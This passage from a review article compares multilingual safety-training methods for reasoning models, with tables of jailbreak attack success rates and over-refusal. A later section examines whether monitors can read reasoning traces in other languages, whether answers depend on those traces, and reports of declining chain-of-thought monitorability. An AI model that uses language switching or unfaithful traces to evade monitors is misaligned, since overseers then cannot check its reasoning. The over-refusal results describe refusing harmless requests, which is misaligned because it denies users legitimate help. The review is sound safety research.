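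The announcement gives no results for non-English requests and doesn't specify the languages of the training prompts. Its closest example is a sample trace in which o1 receives a request in a simple letter-substitution code, decodes it into English, identifies the relevant policy and refuses. o1 could treat a Swahili request in much the same way, but translation can lose meaning, whereas decoding recovers the exact English wording.

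*STAR-1* (2025) applied the idea to open-weight models with much less data. Researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted requests into these categories, and DeepSeek-R1 then reasoned about each request using the matching policy. The final training set has only about 1,000 examples, so translating all of it is affordable.

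### Translating the requests or the reasoning

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (January 2026), Al Sahili extended *STAR-1* from English to Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen that already reasoned in the user's language. GPT-4o mini translated the examples, and a Llama 3 model judged the answers.

The table gives the share of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and JBB, averaged over the five languages. Each gain is the improvement over the row above, in percentage points.

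| Training examples | StrongREJECT | Gain | JBB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | | 0.570 | |
| English only | 0.660 | +28.6 | 0.754 | +18.4 |
| Translated requests, English traces | 0.805 | +14.5 | 0.832 | +7.8 |
| Translated requests and traces | 0.826 | +2.1 | 0.842 | +1.0 |

Training on English examples alone produced the largest single improvement. Translating the requests and the reasoning added another 16.6 points on StrongREJECT, 14.5 from the requests and only 2.1 from the reasoning. Al Sahili concludes that translating the reasoning matters, but these numbers are weak support for that. The post gives no error bars, and even with 300 requests in each language, a 2.1-point difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

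The benefit of translating the requests is much larger, but part of it could come from extra training. The post doesn't give the totals, but translating 1,000 examples into each language would produce about five times as much data as the English-only condition had. Extra training could also explain why the model trained on translated traces often beat the English-only one even on English requests. That result surprised Al Sahili, who suggests instead that seeing the same safety logic in several languages helps the model generalise. Repeating the English examples until the totals matched would help separate these explanations.

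Al Sahili argues that translated traces help because a model trained on English traces has to transfer what it learned to reasoning in Thai. This assumes that the model still reasons in Thai after training, but Al Sahili doesn't report which language the trained models reasoned in. In the s1 experiment described earlier, 1,000 English traces were enough to make Qwen2.5-Instruct reason mostly in English. If the same happened here, the last two rows of the table show almost no difference in safety between English and target-language reasoning, much like Tam and colleagues' results.

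The language of the refusals is also unclear. Al Sahili labels the last condition "translated questions and answers", which suggests that the refusals stayed in English when the traces did. If so, the 2.1 points are the combined effect of translating the traces and the refusals.

The experiment did not measure over-refusal, covered only one small model and relied on one automated judge. The averages hide some variation, and Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern on JBB. For now, the results favour translating the requests, while translating the traces looks optional.

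### English requests with translated refusals

E-Proxy, short for "English as Defense Proxy", does nearly the reverse. It keeps the harmful requests in English and translates only the refusals. Zhang, Guo and colleagues designed it after finding that models often fail to refuse in a low-resource language even when the request is in English. To make a training example, they:

1. take a harmful request in English
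2. put an instruction in front of it, such as "Please answer in Javanese"
3. pair it with a fixed refusal in Javanese.

They did this for 50 requests in each of ten languages and fine-tuned two models on the resulting 500 examples. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) on MultiJail and accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions in five languages other than English.

| Defence | Llama3-8B, ASR | Llama3-8B, accuracy | DeepSeek-7B, ASR | DeepSeek-7B, accuracy |
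|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 47.0% | 22.4% | 31.6% |
| Prompt to think and answer in English | 3.1% | not tested | 9.3% | not tested |
| Training on translated requests and refusals | 1.1% | 25.2% | 2.2% | 30.0% |
| E-Proxy | 0.2% | 44.2% | 0.9% | 30.6% |

With E-Proxy, Llama3-8B gave about seven harmful answers to MultiJail's 3,150 requests, most of which were not in English. Training on English requests therefore carried over to requests in other languages.

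Training on translated requests was nearly as safe but reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy to about the level of guessing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute such losses to models learning to refuse regardless of input. They also found that a single training step changed the direction of a model's weights less with English requests than with translated ones. This fits their view that E-Proxy uses refusal skills the model already has.

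Exam questions are only a rough check for over-refusal. They would reveal a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. E-Proxy's training examples are all refusals, so a test like XSTest in several languages would be more informative.

The prompt in the table, often described as "think in English", told the models to answer in English as well, so the result doesn't directly apply to English reasoning. The prompt removed 72% of Llama3-8B's harmful answers and 59% of DeepSeek-7B's without training. E-Proxy did better, but neither model writes a reasoning trace, so nobody knows whether the advantage would hold for reasoning models.

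### Is English-only training enough?

The E-Proxy comparison has no version trained entirely in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested English-only training in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (June 2026), using RefusEU, a new dataset covering 12 European languages. They started with Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so training had to make the models refuse again.

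The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request. Here each pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful one. The table shows the average ASR over all 12 languages and, for the larger model, over the six they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

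| Training data | Examples | 8B model | 70B model | 70B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. Their results for the 70B model support this, especially in Slovenian, where the attack success rate was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. Their results for the 8B model do not, since it was slightly safer after English-only training.

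After English-only training, however, the share of the smaller model's answers that were in the language of the request fell by nearly 40 percentage points in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English, that could explain why it refused so reliably, but some users wouldn't be able to read the refusals. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

The 12-language version also had 12 times as many examples as the English-only one, an imbalance that may also exist in Al Sahili's experiment. Separate runs on the 8B model avoid this problem because each used the same number of examples in a single language. Averaging the published results over all 12 test languages gives an ASR of 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. The model trained in Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. A developer who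 can train in only one language should therefore probably choose English, even though several languages worked much better for the 70B model.

General knowledge scores barely changed in these experiments, but the researchers did not test over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested it after training models in 44 languages on refusals and on helpful answers to matching harmless requests. The models were first fine-tuned, then trained with DPO on their own answers. The table shows the results on a multilingual version of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Each cell gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO.

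| Model | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |

Safety also improved nearly as much in languages outside the training set as in those within it. But fine-tuning raised over-refusal in all three models, even though the data included harmless requests. DPO reversed most of the increase in Llama but left Olmo refusing about a fifth of harmless requests. The true rates may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama also lost 15.5 points on school maths.

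### When copying refusals makes a model less safe

RefusEU and *How I Aligned Your Model* trained models on answers rather than safety reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that this can make models less safe. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models to copy the answers, without reasoning traces.

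On MultiJail, o1-mini had an ASR of only 3.1%, but all three students had a higher ASR after copying it.

| Student | Before training | After copying all answers | After copying simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen were statistically significant, but the increase for Llama was not. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

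The most likely cause is the type of answer. A language model classified 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or responses to risky role-play. A student model that is given only such an answer may learn to engage with sensitive requests without learning which ones o1-mini would refuse. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before any training, but Gemma was still less safe than it had been at the start.

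Models can therefore learn to refuse without seeing any reasoning, at least when the refusals are simple. Traces might make the boundary cases useful by showing why o1-mini answered one request and refused another, but the study did not include traces in any condition. It also did not measure over-refusal, which could easily rise when a model trains only on simple refusals. School maths scores fell after training on either dataset, for example from 92.1% to about 87.6% for Qwen3-8B.

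Better fluency may have contributed to the harm in some languages. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. That share fell by about 10 percentage points after training on all the answers, and the share of harmful answers rose by a similar amount.

### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student, so it doesn't need another model's answers. For a harmful request in Bengali, the teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English but answer in Bengali. The student gets only the Bengali request. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

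The method thus uses English reasoning to produce the training signal, and developers don't have to translate any traces or answers. It gives the most weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

weight = (1 − teacher's uncertainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's top choice)

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. Suppose the teacher's uncertainty is 0.1 at the first word of a refusal, and the student gives that word a probability of 0.05. The weight is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If the student had given the word a probability of 0.95, the weight would be 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the student would depart from a refusal.

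Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and report that this improved safety in other languages too and preserved general abilities. They also tested seven standard fine-tuning methods on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.7% to 17.1%, but raised it in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%. In Swahili, the rate was about 95% before training and stayed there with all seven methods. Many of the Swahili attacks counted as successful may have produced nothing dangerous, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues often found this model's Swahili answers unusable.

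Self-distillation can only pass on safety that the teacher has. If the teacher reasons safely in English and then writes a harmful answer in Bengali, the student learns from that answer too. The consistency reward that Zhang, Yu and colleagues used in ACTR directly addresses this mismatch.

### Separate classifiers that reason

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train a second model to check messages for harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, built such a classifier, ConsistentGuard, from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1,000 English examples. Training had three stages:

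1. **Imitation.** The model learned from traces by DeepSeek V3 that interpret the message, match it against rules and then give a verdict.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO rewarded correct verdicts and traces of about 512 tokens with little repetition. The length target keeps the classifier reasonably fast.
3. **Alignment across languages.** The researchers translated the examples into five languages and looked for cases that the model judged correctly in one language but not in another. They then trained it to prefer the successful reasoning when it saw the message in the language where it had failed.

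The third stage can pair a Bengali message with English reasoning, since English is often the language in which the model succeeds. It therefore resembles Al Sahili's condition with translated requests and English traces.

Chen and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the scores for detecting harmful and harmless messages. A classifier that flagged everything would score badly, so the measure reflects over-refusal, which they don't report separately. The table gives the scores on two benchmarks.

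| Classifier | OpenAI Moderation, English | OpenAI Moderation, Bengali | ToxicChat, English | ToxicChat, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.7 | 74.6 | 71.2 | 66.5 |
| GuardReasoner (3B) | 74.9 | 70.5 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| ConsistentGuard (3B) | 78.9 | 72.1 | 84.3 | 73.6 |

ConsistentGuard roughly matched GuardReasoner, another reasoning classifier, with far fewer training examples than GuardReasoner's 127,600. However, it did not close the language gap. The third stage raised the Bengali scores by less than a point on each benchmark. The gap between English and Bengali grew from 6.3 to 6.8 points on OpenAI Moderation and shrank from 11.9 to 10.7 on ToxicChat. Chen and colleagues also observe that reasoning can widen the gap between languages, even when it improves accuracy in all of them.

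There is little evidence on the multilingual safety of larger reasoning classifiers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, from October 2025, evaluates its classifiers in 14 languages using MMMLU, a translated test of academic knowledge. They matched the gpt-oss models, which suggests that they kept their general abilities in those languages, but the test doesn't measure whether they recognise harmful messages.

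Reasoning also takes time, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select content for its internal reasoning classifier. If the smaller classifiers miss a harmful message in Swahili, the reasoning classifier may never assess it, whatever language it was trained to reason in.

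## Can users and monitors check reasoning in a language other than the user's?

Users may want to check a reasoning trace, and so may the developer's monitor, a person or another AI model that looks for signs of harmful behaviour. An English trace may suit the monitor but not the user.

A developer who trains a model to reason in its users' language may struggle to get English traces for its own staff. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on Greek questions and found no Greek reasoning in 1,000 traces. After fine-tuning, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. But when told to think in English, they did so less than half the time, and reinforcement learning raised that rate by only 9.1 percentage points.

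### Readable to whom?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a language model to score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the trace unaided. Coverage is whether the trace contains, in any language, all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The table applies their rules to a Swahili request.

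| Trace | Highest legibility | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili throughout | 4 | 4 |
| English with a few Swahili quotations | 1 | 4 |
| English throughout | 0 | 4 |

A complete, clearly written English trace therefore gets the same legibility score as gibberish. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. They acknowledge that the rule may not suit models that reason mainly in one language, and say a later version could accept any high-resource language.

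Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum legibility score, but the test questions were mostly in English. A model that reasons in English about nearly every Swahili request would score close to zero on those requests.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list language drift as a threat to readability. The July version of their proposal measured readability as the share of a trace written in human language, so an English trace for a Swahili user would have passed. The current version measures how easily a human can follow the reasoning, so the result will depend on which languages that person reads.

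Readability is only one of their five conditions for monitoring. The other four are that the model needs the trace for complex reasoning, the trace reflects the model's actual computation, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and reading the trace adds to what the monitor can learn from the model's actions.

### Swapping traces between languages

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces in different languages contain equally good reasoning, and whether answers depend on them. The study ran six R1-Distill models and two Qwen3 models on school maths (MGSM), the harder AIME problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions in 15 languages.

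First they made the models think in the language of the question, using either an instruction or a prefill. As Qi and colleagues had found, prefills controlled the language better but often lowered accuracy. The loss varied greatly by model. On Swahili knowledge questions, the prefill raised the share of Qwen3-14B's reasoning in Swahili from 2% to 96%, but accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, about the level of guessing. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the share rose from 6% to 90% and accuracy barely changed (63% to 62%).

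Next, they used trace substitution, pairing a question in one language with the trace the model had written for the same question in another. They did this with three sets of traces:

- traces written under the instruction, many of them in English
- traces written with the prefill, mostly in the language of the question
- the prefilled traces after Google Translate had put them into English.

The table shows R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy on MGSM with the second and third sets.

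| Trace from | English questions, original trace | English questions, translated trace | Swahili questions, original trace | Swahili questions, translated trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | – | 85% | – |
| Chinese | 87% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Thai | 81% | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| Bengali | 65% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Telugu | 41% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Swahili | 33% | 35% | 26% | 28% |

Accuracy depended far more on the source of the trace than on the language of the question. The model solved 85% of the Swahili problems with an English trace and 26% with its own Swahili trace. A Swahili trace reduced accuracy on English problems to 33%.

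Translating a poor Swahili trace into English hardly helped, so its weakness was mostly in the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues say the model usually did better when they translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English, and suggest that it uses English traces better. Their figures support this only weakly for Swahili, where the gains were at most 3 points. For Telugu, translation lowered accuracy on questions in ten of the eleven languages.

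The language of the question also had some effect. With the same German traces, the model solved 84% of English problems but only 68% of German ones.

Zhao and colleagues also measured consistency, the overlap between the problems a model solves with its own trace and with a substituted one:

consistency = problems solved with both traces / problems solved with at least one

English traces gave a consistency of 0.80 on German questions and 0.31 on Swahili ones. The difference in accuracy explains the lower figure, so it isn't evidence that the traces lead to conflicting answers. Swahili traces solved 26% of the problems and English traces 85%, so consistency couldn't exceed 26/85, or 0.31. The English traces must therefore have solved nearly all the problems that the Swahili traces did, and many more.

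### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A monitor learns little from a readable trace if the model would have given the same answer without it. In that case, a reassuring trace would not show that the answer is safe, and correcting a mistake in the trace would not change the answer. For example, the request for permission to solve a maths problem that opens the Japanese traces looks meaningful but is probably padding.

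Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They can't observe this directly, so Zhao and colleagues removed the first, middle or last third of each trace, or changed a number in its last sentence, and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows how often models gave the inserted wrong number as their answer on MGSM.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
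|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. This pattern is clearest in the 14B and 32B R1-Distill-Qwen models. In the 32B model, the inserted error eliminated 16% of correct answers in English and 63% to 75% in nine other languages. The pattern does not hold for the smaller models, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B copied the error least often in Chinese.

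Removing the last third of each trace gave less consistent results. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 27% of its correct answers in English, 16% in Chinese and 43% in Swahili. In Telugu, its accuracy rose by 22 points, perhaps because the ends of its Telugu traces were repetitive or confused.

The Qwen3 models rarely copied the inserted number. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen the test problems in training. But Qwen3-14B lost 79% of its correct English answers when the last third was missing, which would be surprising if it had memorised the problems. Perhaps the last third states the answer several times, so changing one number leaves other copies of the answer in place, while cutting the section removes them all.

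An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the model didn't use the trace or that it corrected the error. These tests also changed the languages of the question and the trace together, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning in English about a Swahili question. The swaps come closer to isolating it, and the English trace made a large difference in them.

That result may not apply to safety, because a trace can determine the answer to a maths problem yet have little influence on whether a model refuses a request. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave models the trace from the English version of a harmful request, attack success rates hardly changed.

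### Dependence also varies by task

Resck, Sun and colleagues (October 2026) proposed in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that models rely on their written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. They tested four non-reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in eight languages. In each chain of thought, they tried to replace one word with its opposite, then measured whether the model became less confident in its original answer.

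On knowledge questions, the change noticeably lowered that confidence for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among questions the models had answered in both languages, it altered only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On reasoning questions, mostly maths, the counts were much closer (73 and 40). This fits the hypothesis, since a model has to work out the answer to a maths problem in any language.

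The size of the effect is uncertain. Models produced a usable chain and answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones. The edits often changed more than the intended word, especially in Bengali and Swahili. When the researchers kept only clean edits, the trend on knowledge questions was weaker but still significant.

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have tested it least. If so, traces are most useful for monitoring in the languages that the fewest safety staff can read. But even when an answer depends on a trace, the trace can leave out something important, and translation can't recover it. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Onyame and colleagues in which models almost never mentioned misleading hints in their reasoning.

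*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a monitor may see an incorrect derivation even when it reads a trace that the model needs.

### Translating or summarising the trace for the user

A developer could keep the English trace for its monitor and show the user a translation. OpenAI did something similar with o3-mini in February 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, OpenAI hid the raw trace and showed users a version it had simplified, stripped of unsafe content and translated into their language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes users who objected that this was still only a summary.

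Even a summary can reveal some misunderstandings. In the Hindi pen-pal problem described earlier, QwQ-32B wrote in its English trace that Mike sends two letters in total. A Hindi translation would let the user spot that mistake. Zhao and colleagues' swaps are also mildly encouraging, because most traces were about as useful to the model after machine translation. But those traces were translated into English and were about school maths, where much of the content is numbers. Translating a discussion of an insult into Swahili is harder.

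Translating the reasoning back into the user's language can also hide an error. Suppose a user writes "banana" as a slur and the model reasons in English about the fruit. If the translation restores the user's original word, the user may not notice that the model took it literally.

Some translations also omit a model's false starts and corrections. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that asking a translator to render a chain of thought "returns a tidy summary". They wanted training data that showed a model trying an idea, noticing a flaw and correcting it, so they had models solve the problems afresh in Greek. A user who reads such a summary would miss the false starts, where a misunderstanding may be easiest to see. Removing unsafe content could similarly delete the passage that explains a refusal.

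If the model reasoned again in the user's language, it would produce a new attempt at the problem, not a translation of the reasoning behind the answer the user received. Saji and colleagues found that on MGSM, QwQ-32B broke problems into steps, checked its work and abandoned failed approaches more often when reasoning in English than in the language of the question.

Even a perfect translation shows only what is in the trace, not whether the trace influenced the answer. A model can give an unsafe answer after safe reasoning. A user who can't see the original trace also has to trust the developer's translation.

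### Can monitors read other languages?

An AI monitor may be able to read Swahili even if nobody on the safety team can, but it may be less accurate in Swahili than in English. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested were less accurate in Bengali than in English, though they judged messages rather than reasoning traces.

Direct tests of how well monitors catch misbehaviour in non-English or mixed-language traces are hard to find. One of the closest is *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026), in which AI judges checked reasoning about Turkish and Portuguese maths problems. In samples of 300 judgements for each judge and test, all four judges wrote 78% to 100% entirely in English and none in Turkish or Portuguese, whatever the language of the trace. A judge that reasons in English about a Turkish trace could make the same kind of translation error as the model it is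 checking.

The paper also tested whether judges would notice errors inserted into traces, but none of those traces was in Turkish or Portuguese. Its other results can't show how well judges would notice errors in those languages, because the language of a trace depended largely on which model wrote it. If judges approved fewer Turkish traces, the cause could be the language or the model. The judges were also looking for faulty maths, which is a different task from spotting harmful intent.

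Resck and colleagues describe a Persian study in which faithfulness, as rated by an AI judge, depended more on the model and the dataset than on the prompt language. They caution that such a judge can assess only whether a trace appears to support the answer, not whether the model used the trace.

Davies and Bearman want developers of closed models to give qualified third parties access to the raw traces, which would make such tests possible. The need has grown because OpenAI reported in September 2026 "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind has called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models.
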